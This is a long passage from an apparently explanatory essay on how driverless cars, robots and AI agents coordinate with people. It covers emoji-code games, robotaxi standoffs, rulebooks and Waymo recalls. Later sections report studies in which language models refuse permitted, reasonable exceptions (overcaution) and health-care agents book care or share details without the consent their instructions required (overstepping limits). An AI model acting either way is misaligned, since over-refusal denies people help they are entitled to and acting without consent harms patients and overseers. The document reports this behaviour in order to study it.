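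Agents that can exchange messages have a chance to create a convention as they go. *SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tests this with a bomb-defusal game for three agents. The first can see the bomb and speak, but can't hear. The second has the manual that explains which wire to cut, but can communicate only with hand emoji. The third can cut the wire, but can't see. The manual is useless until the team agrees on what the gestures mean. In one illustration, the agent with the manual makes a gesture for "wire 3", its teammate takes it to mean "yes", and the bomb goes off.

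Seven models defused the bomb in 49% of 1,512 games, with success rates from 20% for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Some teams invented simple gesture codes, and others used Morse code or encoded the entire manual. The ranking of models is unreliable because Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for three of them to save money. Qwen's success rate rose to 60% with reasoning on and no limit on its length.

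A comparison within one model is more informative. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when a single agent had all the information and could cut the wire, but only 41% as a team of three. The gap was largest in puzzles where a light changed colour every round. The single agent always solved these, while the team solved 28% of the standard versions and none of the harder ones. A code that takes several rounds to deliver an answer is useless if the answer has changed by then. A driver who takes too long to respond to an offer at a junction has the same problem.

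Li and colleagues traced about 60% of the 771 losses to communication. Some teams had no shared code, while others had one but misread a message, told the wrong teammate, or took too long. General advice did not help GPT-5.6-Luna, even when the advice spelled out a procedure for the team. Advice seems better at steering agents away from a bad option, as in Cat and Dog, than at teaching them to build something together.

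Each team consisted of three copies of one model, so the game tests whether agents can invent a code with copies of themselves, but not with strangers. Neither study had agents adapt to human partners over repeated meetings. Hayler and colleagues leave that for future work, along with learning from a few successful examples, as a self-driving car might learn from human drivers.

### Three companies on one street in Austin

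The three-car standoff in Austin in October 2026 looks like cross-play on a real road. According to 快科技, a Chinese technology news outlet, video of the standoff shows a white Waymo Jaguar and a box-shaped Zoox meeting head-on in a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. A Tesla Cybercab is also involved. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post that includes the video, identifies the same three companies and credits the footage to amused pedestrians. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives the companies' explanations or describes how the standoff ended.

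According to the person filming, as reported by 快科技, the Waymo edged forward and would not give way, while the Cybercab tried to reverse to make room but went back and forth several times without clearing the jam. 快科技 itself commented that the companies' systems can't negotiate with one another, and that human drivers would have sorted it out with eye contact, gestures or tacit understanding.

That diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't quite fit the description. If the only problem had been that nobody knew who should yield, one car pushing forward and another backing up should have solved it. The Cybercab may have had too little room behind it, or the Zoox may have been in the way. The Cybercab may also have moved forward again before the others used the space, which would be a failure of timing. It's unclear from the accounts which of these happened.

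Another standoff in Austin a few days later had a simpler cause. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays a Cybercab passenger's photographs and account, in which a Waymo turned right at a light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab while a second Waymo came up behind. The first Waymo had broken a clear rule about lanes, which a shared convention about narrow streets would not have prevented.

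The companies could agree on a written principle for streets where no rule decides. "Waymo goes first" would fail the other-play test, because any company's name could replace Waymo's. A principle that would pass is "the car with the shortest clear distance to reverse backs up", because it depends on a real difference between the cars. It would work only if the cars measured the same distances and the car in front then moved promptly into the space. If the distances were nearly equal, the companies would still have to agree on an arbitrary tie-break in advance. A human driver would not know the tie-break, and could learn it only by watching which car backed up.

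## Yielding, asserting and being taken advantage of

A person who meets driverless cars on the same narrow street every day may simply learn that the cars always give way, instead of learning a tie-break. In the go-or-wait game, a driver who knows this should always go, because when the car waits, going scores 3 and waiting scores 0. The car still gets 1 point for going second, which is a decent result for a single meeting.

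The car does much worse if another rival arrives before it can take its turn, as happened to the self-driving car that let five others go first. Suppose time at a junction is divided into four-second slots. A rival turns up in 90% of them and always goes first, so the car can go only in the 10% that stay empty. It takes 10 slots on average, or 40 seconds, including the one in which it goes. About 12% of the time it will still be waiting after 80 seconds. Because the other cars keep moving, this is starvation rather than deadlock.

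A little assertiveness can shorten the car's wait considerably, even if the car still loses most encounters. If one rival in five gives way when the car edges forward, its chance of going in any slot rises from 10% to 28%, and the average wait falls to about 14 seconds.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also get stuck when nobody is taking advantage of it. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). A simple planner predicts where each person will be, rules out those places, and looks for a path through the remaining space. In a dense crowd there may be no path left, so the robot halts or, as *Frozone* (2020) describes, moves back and forth without getting anywhere.

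The trouble is partly that predictions get less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot, 2 metres apart, and the robot needs 1 metre to pass between them. If its planner allows for each person to drift 30 centimetres sideways per second, the predicted gap shrinks by up to 60 centimetres per second. In less than two seconds it could be too narrow, even if both people intend to walk straight on.

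*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows every pedestrian's path exactly, because it still has no model of cooperation. Three friends walking abreast down a corridor would step aside for someone coming the other way. A planner that treats their current paths as fixed finds no way through, because the gap will open only once the robot approaches. Trautman and Krause addressed this by predicting the robot's path and the people's paths together, assuming that everyone makes some room for everyone else.

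The assumption that people will cooperate fails if one of them is looking at a phone. *Frozone* therefore presents a way to reduce robot freezing that doesn't rely on cooperation, in crowds of up to one person per square metre. This makes sense where the robot can go round people. But a car can't go round an oncoming one at a gap wide enough for only one car, so its planner has to estimate what the other driver will do.

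### Planners that expect a reaction

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues described a planner that chose a car's actions partly for their effect on a human driver. The planner first learned from examples of human driving what drivers seem to want, such as making progress and not hitting anything. It then predicted how a driver with those wants would respond to each move the car could make, and picked the move with the best overall result.

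When the researchers gave the car the goal of getting a human driver to cross a junction first, it backed up slightly. The planner had found that a driver with more room in front would go; nobody had programmed reversing as a signal. In other simulated scenes, the car merged ahead of a driver to make them slow down. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applied the idea to overall traffic flow.

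More recent planners also test how other drivers react. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) points out that if a car never provokes a reaction, it may assume the driver stuck behind it doesn't want to go faster. Its planner probes for the driver's preferred speed. If the driver is in a hurry, the car slows down to block them just as the widest gap in the next lane comes up, so the driver changes lanes. The merging planner in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) speeds up briefly on the slip road and observes how drivers on the main road respond. In one simulation, it passed up the space in front of an aggressive driver and merged ahead of a more cautious one further back. When every driver was aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could join.

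These planners can choose badly when they mispredict what the other person will do. In the go-or-wait game, going is the better choice only if the other driver has less than about a 21% chance of going too. Suppose a planner estimates that chance at 10% when it is really 40%. It calculates that going will average 1.7 points, but going actually averages −2.2, while waiting averages 0.4. The estimate could be wrong because the other driver is bolder than those in the training data or hasn't noticed the car.

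The driver also has to understand what the car is doing, which can be hard even when the car's planner takes people's reactions into account. A simulated driver responds to being blocked by changing lanes, but a real one may think the car ahead is braking out of spite. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) tested a similar planner on people in merging scenarios. Participants needed more time to understand the automated car's behaviour, and some found it less predictable than human driving.

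### Why people might push in

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball (2016) thinks that driverless cars' caution will change how people behave. Pedestrians usually let cars go first today, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, and it follows the law. If it has enough room to brake, one pedestrian after another can safely step out in front of it.

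As a result, Millard-Ball expects driverless cars to be slow in dense city centres and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. The cars might also exploit one another by cutting in, since each could count on the other to brake. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and penalising jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

Some of this would hardly count as exploitation, such as when a pedestrian finally dares to use a right of way that the law already grants. Millard-Ball's argument also leaves out courtesy, habit and doubts about whether the car's sensors work. In an interview on HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball called the model "certainly not a prediction" and described it as a structured way to look at several possible outcomes.

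*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with a model in which a car and a pedestrian repeatedly choose fast or slow as they approach. Soni and Fox later tested the model on a real vehicle. In the model, if position is the only signal, the best strategies for both sides must include some chance of a collision. If the car always yielded, there would be no such chance, and the pedestrian would never have a reason to yield. The car therefore has to keep going occasionally, so that pedestrians can't be sure it will stop.

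Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call deliberately provoking an occasional crash unethical and propose milder penalties that the car can impose more often. Suppose a pedestrian would lose two seconds by waiting. A one-in-a-million chance of a collision that the pedestrian considers as bad as losing two million seconds has an expected loss of two seconds. A 50% chance of a brief discomfort that feels as bad as losing four seconds has the same expected loss. In the model, the milder penalty therefore deters the pedestrian equally well without injuring anyone.

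Camara and Fox mention horns and even jets of water, but they mainly explore the discomfort people feel when something comes too close. The size of that penalty is unclear. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, the best fit treated a collision as equivalent to about three seconds of delay. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, people acted as if avoiding a collision was worth almost any delay.

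A car that comes uncomfortably close also can't easily tell someone who is taking advantage of it from someone who walks slowly or hasn't seen it. The result about collisions assumes that the car's position is its only signal and that people yield only when doing so benefits them. If many people give way for other reasons, the car needs to pose much less of a threat, so it matters how people actually treat driverless cars.

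### Whether people take advantage

Human drivers do cut in closer to driverless cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched Waymo's public driving data for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cases in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of a human-driven car nearby:

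| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Differences in speed don't fully explain the shorter gaps, because they remained when the researchers compared cases with similar speeds (7.51 metres against 9.25).

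It is less clear that these drivers were exploiting the Waymo. The tightest cut-ins, under 5 metres, were rarer in front of Waymos, although drivers who count on a car to brake might attempt more of them. In 91% of the Waymo cases, the gap was not closing when the other car crossed over, which makes a short gap less dangerous than it sounds. The higher speeds may show that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them, as Alhuraish and colleagues infer, but faster drivers overtaking a slower car would produce the same pattern.

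Alhuraish and colleagues accept that drivers may simply trust the Waymo's brakes, and that Waymos may attract these manoeuvres by leaving more space ahead. They recommend that planners allow an extra 2 metres. But if the car does this by staying further back, it will leave even more room for the next driver.

Other research on drivers is mixed. In a 2022 field experiment that Alhuraish and colleagues cite, drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle and followed it more closely. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews work in which only aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive towards automated cars. It also reviews work that attributes the change to how much drivers trust the technology rather than how the cars drive. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a finding that fits the trust explanation, in which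 people behaved differently only when they could see that the car was automated.

Pedestrians seem bolder around driverless cars in surveys than in virtual reality. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than in front of a human driver. In a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles, 60 people hesitated before driverless cars and took longer to cross. However, they accepted shorter gaps when a driverless car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were approaching in the far one, which is worrying because the driverless car can't stop the traffic in the other lane.

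Economic games show more clearly that some people treat cooperative machines differently, because researchers can hold everything else constant. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play one of two games for small sums and compared them with 604 people in the United States. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who could then give them both 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Participants in the United States cooperated less with an artificial agent than with a person, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Participants in Japan treated both alike, although the researchers had predicted that they, too, would exploit machines. Millard-Ball's argument may therefore apply more in some countries than in others.

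An agent that looks after its own interests can get more cooperation from people than one that always cooperates. Wang, Song and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 people for *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026). In each of ten rounds, people exchanged messages with a new partner before playing. Some partners were LLM agents, and people knew when their partner was one. One type of agent always cooperated, one was selfish, and a third, "fair" type balanced its own interest against the joint one while slightly favouring itself. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people, but significantly less with the agents that always cooperated.

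The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. The three types of agent also differed in how they wrote and reasoned, so this result doesn't show that a machine should lie now and then. A more cautious reading is that people reciprocate when a partner clearly has interests of its own. Nobody could get hurt in these games, so they are better evidence of attitudes to machines than of what people will risk at a kerb.

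### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has made its cars more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars in San Francisco that used to wait politely when they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

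One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. The passenger now thinks they handle city traffic as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars. Pedestrians had more reason to complain. One man told Bindley that a Waymo at a crossing began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

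Waymo told WDEF that assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable. Fox and colleagues' model, by contrast, works only if pedestrians can't be sure what the car will do. Alhuraish and colleagues also ask whether driverless cars should vary their behaviour a little to discourage exploitation. Waymo's approach seems better wherever a rule or convention already determines whose turn it is, because others can plan around a car that reliably takes its turn. Unpredictability is useful mainly where there is no such rule or convention.

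Waymo's overall safety record is good. Bindley reports that, according to Waymo, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. By June 2026 the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, and Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result. These figures combine the cautious and more assertive versions of the software, so they don't show how the change to more assertive driving affected safety.

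Extra caution isn't always safer. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a cyclist who entered a crossing against a red light and rode into the side of a Waymo that had stopped for unclear reasons. The crash might not have happened if the car had kept moving.

Problems continued in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. Assertive driving could explain some of the close calls, but so could a failure to notice someone. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting situations they have no set response to. Assertiveness may not help in these situations. For example, a car that has learned to take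 its turn at a stop sign would have no turn to take if a crowd kept walking in front of it.

Bindley's examples mix assertive driving with rule-breaking. A car can stay within the rules while setting off promptly when its turn comes or edging forward to show that it is about to go, but it breaks them if it changes lanes without indicating or makes an illegal U-turn, as one Waymo did in front of police in September 2025. The car stuck in the 40-second queue needs only the legal kind of assertiveness, because it has a right to go. But a car behind a delivery truck on a road with a double yellow line can't get past without crossing the line, however promptly it drives.

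## Bending a rule to let others through

A driver stuck behind a delivery van on a road with a solid centre line usually checks that the other side is clear, then crosses the line to pass. This is norm-bending, which means departing from the letter of a rule to let people proceed, in a way those affected would accept. Here the oncoming lane is empty, so nobody there loses anything, and the drivers queuing behind would do the same.

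A driver who crosses the same line to overtake a slow car is breaking the rule for private gain, because the driver saves time while oncoming drivers bear the risk. In some places the rule includes the exception. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe, so a British driver behind the van isn't bending a rule. A police officer who sees a driver cross illegally and decides not to write a ticket is using official discretion, which excuses one breach without changing the rule.

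Other cases are harder to classify. A driver in a traffic jam with an ambulance behind can put two wheels on the kerb to let it through. This may greatly help the patient and doesn't benefit the driver, but the pavement belongs to pedestrians, and the Highway Code tells drivers to avoid mounting the kerb. Most people would probably accept the manoeuvre on an empty pavement but object if someone had to jump aside. At a four-way stop, a driver who goes before someone who arrived earlier may be pushing in, or may be ending a standoff caused by the other driver looking at a phone. To tell the difference, a driverless car has to infer what the other people want, because the movement is the same in both cases.

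### Going out of turn in Athens

Drivers on an ordinary street take priority against the rules surprisingly often. For *Three Player Interactions in Urban Settings* (2023), Nathanael and Papakostopoulos filmed a junction in a residential part of central Athens for more than 16 hours. The junction joins two narrow one-way streets, one of which has a stop sign. They looked for people who came from the stop sign and crossed ahead of a vehicle that had priority and was less than 25 metres away.

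They found 153 cases, about nine an hour. In 27 of these, someone simply ran the stop sign. In the other 126, a third road user had already held up the vehicle with priority, and the person at the stop sign used the pause to cross. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos call this block-exploiting, and they divide it into four types:

| Type | What the person at the stop sign does | Cases | Cases that added no delay |
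|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | Crosses alongside whoever is holding up the other vehicle | 60 | 48 |
| Ghost-covering | Passes in front of a vehicle that is waiting for someone else | 37 | 31 |
| Sneaking | Creeps up to a slow or turning car, so that the next one has to stop | 18 | 1 |
| Piggybacking | Follows closely behind a vehicle that is already crossing | 11 | 0 |

A car waiting for a family with a pushchair can't use its right of way for the next few seconds. If a scooter from the side street crosses in that time, it doesn't delay the car. This happened in 80 of the 126 cases, which fit the definition of norm-bending well. In another 34, the person set off during the pause but finished after it, delaying the vehicle with priority by about two seconds. In the remaining 12, the person set off after the pause had ended and delayed the other vehicle by just over three seconds. These last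 cases look more like private gain, because the same two road users just go through in a different order and traffic as a whole doesn't benefit.

The drivers seemed to tolerate someone crossing during a pause, but when one vehicle after another slipped through, the car with priority typically began to edge forward, which Nathanael and Papakostopoulos interpret as a complaint. In one sequence, four road users crossed ahead of the waiting vehicle in less than eight seconds. The researchers think such crossings resemble a joint activity more than a game of Chicken, because people who expect to share the road are willing to give up a little priority to keep traffic moving.

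They inferred all this from video and did not interview anyone, so what drivers found acceptable is partly guesswork. Sixteen hours is also far too short to show whether block-exploiting causes crashes. The people at this junction were mostly locals driving slowly, and someone who tried the same thing on a fast road could be killed.

A driverless car would need to recognise block-exploiting even if its developer never let the car do it. When the car stops to let the family with the pushchair cross, the scooter may use the gap too. If the car tracks only the family and sets off as soon as they reach the kerb, it could hit the scooter.

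### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Researchers can study how people judge such acts more safely by asking about queues. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people online when it is acceptable to skip a queue, and analysed answers from 301 participants. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. The 25 cases included a customer who had dropped a soup spoon and needed another, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, and a passenger whose flight left in 20 minutes. Participants also rated how much better or worse off the people involved would be.

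Approval of skipping varied by degrees between cases, whereas a simple rule against it, applied by everyone, would have condemned them all. A rule with a built-in exception, such as letting people skip if they don't want what the others are queuing for, could not explain the pattern either. People's verdicts correlated most closely with their ratings of how things would go if everyone in the same situation skipped the queue. This correlation doesn't establish that the ratings shaped the verdicts, since people who disapproved of an act may have imagined worse consequences, although asking for the verdict before or after the ratings made no difference.

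An earlier experiment isolates the effect better. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, told people about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches more fish. The fish will survive if one or two people use it, but will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he will do no harm. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants thought John could use it. When the others all wanted to use it but had decided not to, only 44% did.

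Levine and colleagues call this way of judging universalization. People ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do something, which is different from asking what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is free to become one and few people want to. In the researchers' model, *n*ᵢ is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and *U*(*n*) is how well things go for the group when *n* people act. The probability that someone finds the act acceptable is

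P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*ᵢ)) + β)).

Here τ sets how strongly the difference between the two imagined worlds affects the verdict, and β tilts the verdict towards yes or no when the worlds are about equally good. With τ at 1 and β at 0, an act that leaves the group 2 points worse off has a 12% chance of approval, and one that leaves it 2 points better off has an 88% chance.

The gap between the two versions of the story suggests that only about a third of participants reasoned this way. In a later experiment that varied the number of interested people, 55% of participants always approved of John's plan and 18% never did.

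Universalization gives sensible answers in the driving cases. If everyone felt free to cross a solid line to get around a parked van on a clear road, few people would need to and traffic would flow better. At a busy four-way stop, nearly everyone would want to go early if they felt free to, and the order of turns would break down. But the answer depends on how one describes the act. The same driver may be crossing a solid line to get around a parked van, which passes the test, and crossing a solid line when in a hurry, which fails it.

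People can judge rule-breaking wrong even when it benefits the group. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, showed people clips from a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue. In one clip, the characters enter a narrow path to a well two at a time, and the queue-jumper sneaks in as a third. This saves the group time overall and delays the others only slightly, but participants judged it wrong. If all eight had rushed for the path, they would have got in one another's way. Across 39 such scenes, people's judgments were affected both by the actual consequences and by what they imagined would happen if everyone did the same.

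One driver at the van can only imagine everyone making the same exception, but when a company allows an exception, something close to that happens, because thousands of its cars run the same software and will all make it.

### Exceptions language models refuse

Language models are often stricter than people when an instruction doesn't fit the case. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people in the United States and 13 models ten situations, each with a policy and a reason to depart from it. Each situation had six versions, which mostly differed in how large an exception they required. In one situation, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the shop charges between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version.

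At $10.01, 92% of people bought the flour, while the models almost always refused. People also considered the size of the breach. 60% accepted an order to an address a hundredth of a mile outside a company's delivery area, but 91% refused one to an address 15 miles outside. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions. Google's models were the most flexible, but they still refused significantly more often than people in 48.

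In one driving situation, someone has fainted on the pavement beyond a red light, and 83% of people said they would drive through the light to help. The models were more flexible here than in most other situations, though generally still stricter than people.

Asking the models to reason more helped little. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rate and people's from 45 percentage points to 41. Prompts to apply an ethical theory did not help much either. Told to consider only consequences, GPT-4o declined to spend the extra cent because the friend might be upset. Training on people's answers worked better:

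| Average gap between the model's and people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on people's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on people's explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other situations | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The last row is the most encouraging because it suggests that the models learned something general about exceptions. A model trained on the price of flour also answered more like people on deliveries and returns. DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to say yes more often, and concluded that they had not. GPT-4o learned from only 50 explanations per situation.

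The experiment allowed only a yes or no answer, whereas a real shopper could call the friend and ask. It also measured agreement with ordinary Americans, who may be too lenient for some jobs. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found a similar reluctance in newer models on a different task. It tested whether 18 versions of models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, would help users get round rules. Some of the rules were fair. Others came from an authority with no right to make them, were unjust or absurd, or had a good reason for an exception. The models helped with 25% of requests to evade rules in this second group and 4% of requests to evade the fair ones. They declined 60% of the second group's requests even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the refusals, the models discussed why the rule might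 not deserve obedience, so poor reasoning about the rule isn't the whole explanation.

Making a model more permissive is a poor remedy. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to get around rules that didn't deserve compliance, but also with 34% of requests to get around fair ones. It was less than twice as likely to help with the first kind of request, whereas the average model was about six times as likely. The users were asking for advice, so these results don't show what the models would do if they were acting themselves.

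Agents that act over many steps can have the opposite fault. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange health care on a patient's behalf. Some booked care without the patient's permission or sent out appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them. In 76% of runs, the agents had read the instructions on when to get consent, but they still often broke them. Successful runs with a breach took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those without one, so the breaches were not shortcuts. Nobody affected had agreed to them, which makes them violations rather than norm-bending. Since agents can apparently be too strict over a cent and still too lax about consent, making them stricter or more lenient across the board would not fix both problems.

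A useful test therefore has to include rules that the agent should keep. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025), which proposes a prompt for handling exceptions, includes a company that must ship everything with one carrier on a day when the carrier's systems are down. In another case, a user wants a smoke detector switched off for 15 minutes, although the agent's main rule is never to disable safety devices. Making an exception sounds practical in both cases, but it is easy to justify only for the shipping rule.

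*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents follow rules most of the time and reason about exceptions only when it is worth the effort. The proposal builds on virtual bargaining, which means acting on the deal people would strike if they could talk. The agent chooses between methods, such as applying a rule or simulating a bargain, by estimating how much each would benefit the parties and subtracting the effort it takes. Suppose following the rule yields a benefit of 40, a simulated bargain would yield 90, and the effort of simulating it counts as 10. The agent should simulate the bargain, because 80 is more than 40. If the bargain would yield only 45, the agent should follow the rule. The difficulty is that the agent has to guess how much better the bargain would be before working it out, and a car approaching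 a junction has little time to do either.

### Ranking the rules

A driverless car can handle some exceptions without bargaining if its developers rank its rules in advance. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. The score for a speed limit, for example, could be the number of seconds the car spends above it.

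A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule has its own rank, the car compares paths on the top rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Choosing a path this way is called minimum-violation planning. Because no path is forbidden, the car can always choose the least bad one.

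The parked van shows how much depends on the list of rules. In this version of an example from Censi and colleagues, the oncoming lane is clear and the car can do one of three things:

| | Collision | Blocking the road | Crossing the line | Passing too close | Lack of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait behind the van** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Squeeze past within the lane** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
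| **Cross the line** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that the rulebook has no rule about blocking the road, and that making progress is its lowest-ranked rule. Waiting breaks only that rule, while both ways of passing the van break a higher one, so the car waits. It will wait for as long as the van stays, because no amount of delay can outweigh even a small violation of a higher-ranked rule.

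Adding a rule against blocking the road, ranked above the rules on lines and clearance, makes waiting the worst option, so the car passes the van. It stays in its lane and passes close to the van if the lane rule ranks above the rule on safe distance, and it crosses the line if the distance rule ranks higher. Censi and colleagues found the same two paths when they ran nuTonomy's planner under each ranking with a stationary vehicle in the road.

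The new rule needs to define "blocking the road" carefully. If every stop behind a stationary vehicle counts, the car will pull out to pass the last car in a queue at a red light. The rule might count only the time after the first 30 seconds, and only when the vehicle ahead does not seem to be waiting for something.

The collision rule has a similar problem. Pulling out always carries slightly more risk than standing still. If any risk scores above zero, waiting wins at the first comparison and the car is stuck again, so someone has to set a threshold below which risk counts as zero.

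Strict ranking also differs from the way people treated the flour, where the size of the breach mattered. A rulebook can come closer to this by giving two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores. A long delay could then outweigh crossing the line by a few centimetres, but someone has to choose the weights.

A more troubling choice arose in a simulated emergency where a car could not avoid hitting one of two vehicles ahead. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. This priority protects the company from blame but makes the crash harder.

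NuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They argue that national regulators, not engineers, should rank the safety and liability rules, after public debate. Even a complete ranking wouldn't resolve every standoff. If oncoming traffic never pauses, the car behind the van still needs another driver to let it out.

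### School buses and work zones

Two recalls of Waymo's software show what can go wrong when a car passes an obstacle too readily or prioritizes the wrong danger. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia failed to follow this rule properly. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on.

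A stopped school bus looks much like the parked van to a planner, since both are large stationary vehicles in the way. A car that treats the bus as an obstruction will plan a path round it. This is only a plausible reading of the fault, because Waymo has not explained it in those terms. The car has to treat the bus differently from the van because children may be crossing in front of it. A rule against passing the bus therefore has to rank above any rule against blocking the road, and the car has to keep applying it for as long as the bus's signals are on.

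Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it now did better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district then reported five more incidents that month and asked the company to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day. Waymo declined and announced the recall in December.

The second recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles. Their software could let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports six incidents in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs that closed a ramp, and seven near San Francisco, where they drove between cones in lanes with active construction. One San Francisco passenger said the car sped up among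 the signs and lights and that police chased it.

The recall notice gives two possible causes, which need different repairs. The cars may have failed to recognize the work zone, or they may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If a car doesn't recognize the cones as a closure, the rule about closed lanes never applies, so changing the rule's ranking won't help. If it recognizes the closure and enters anyway to get away from merging traffic, the ranking is at fault.

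The second kind of error is easy to make when rules are strictly ranked. If keeping a metre from other vehicles ranks above staying out of closed lanes, a car will enter a work zone at speed to gain the last ten centimetres of that metre. A human driver would accept the smaller gap or slow down. The notice doesn't show that Waymo's software ranks its rules this way, but any system that weighs one danger against another can misjudge them. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on getting the cars to detect and avoid work zones.

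In both recalls, the exception put people other than the passenger at risk, and the children and road workers had not agreed to it. The rules involved also exist for rare moments when a mistake can kill. A developer could let a car bend rules about lines and turns but not rules like these. This would prevent deliberate exceptions, though it would not have helped a car that failed to recognize the work zone.

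### What the law allows

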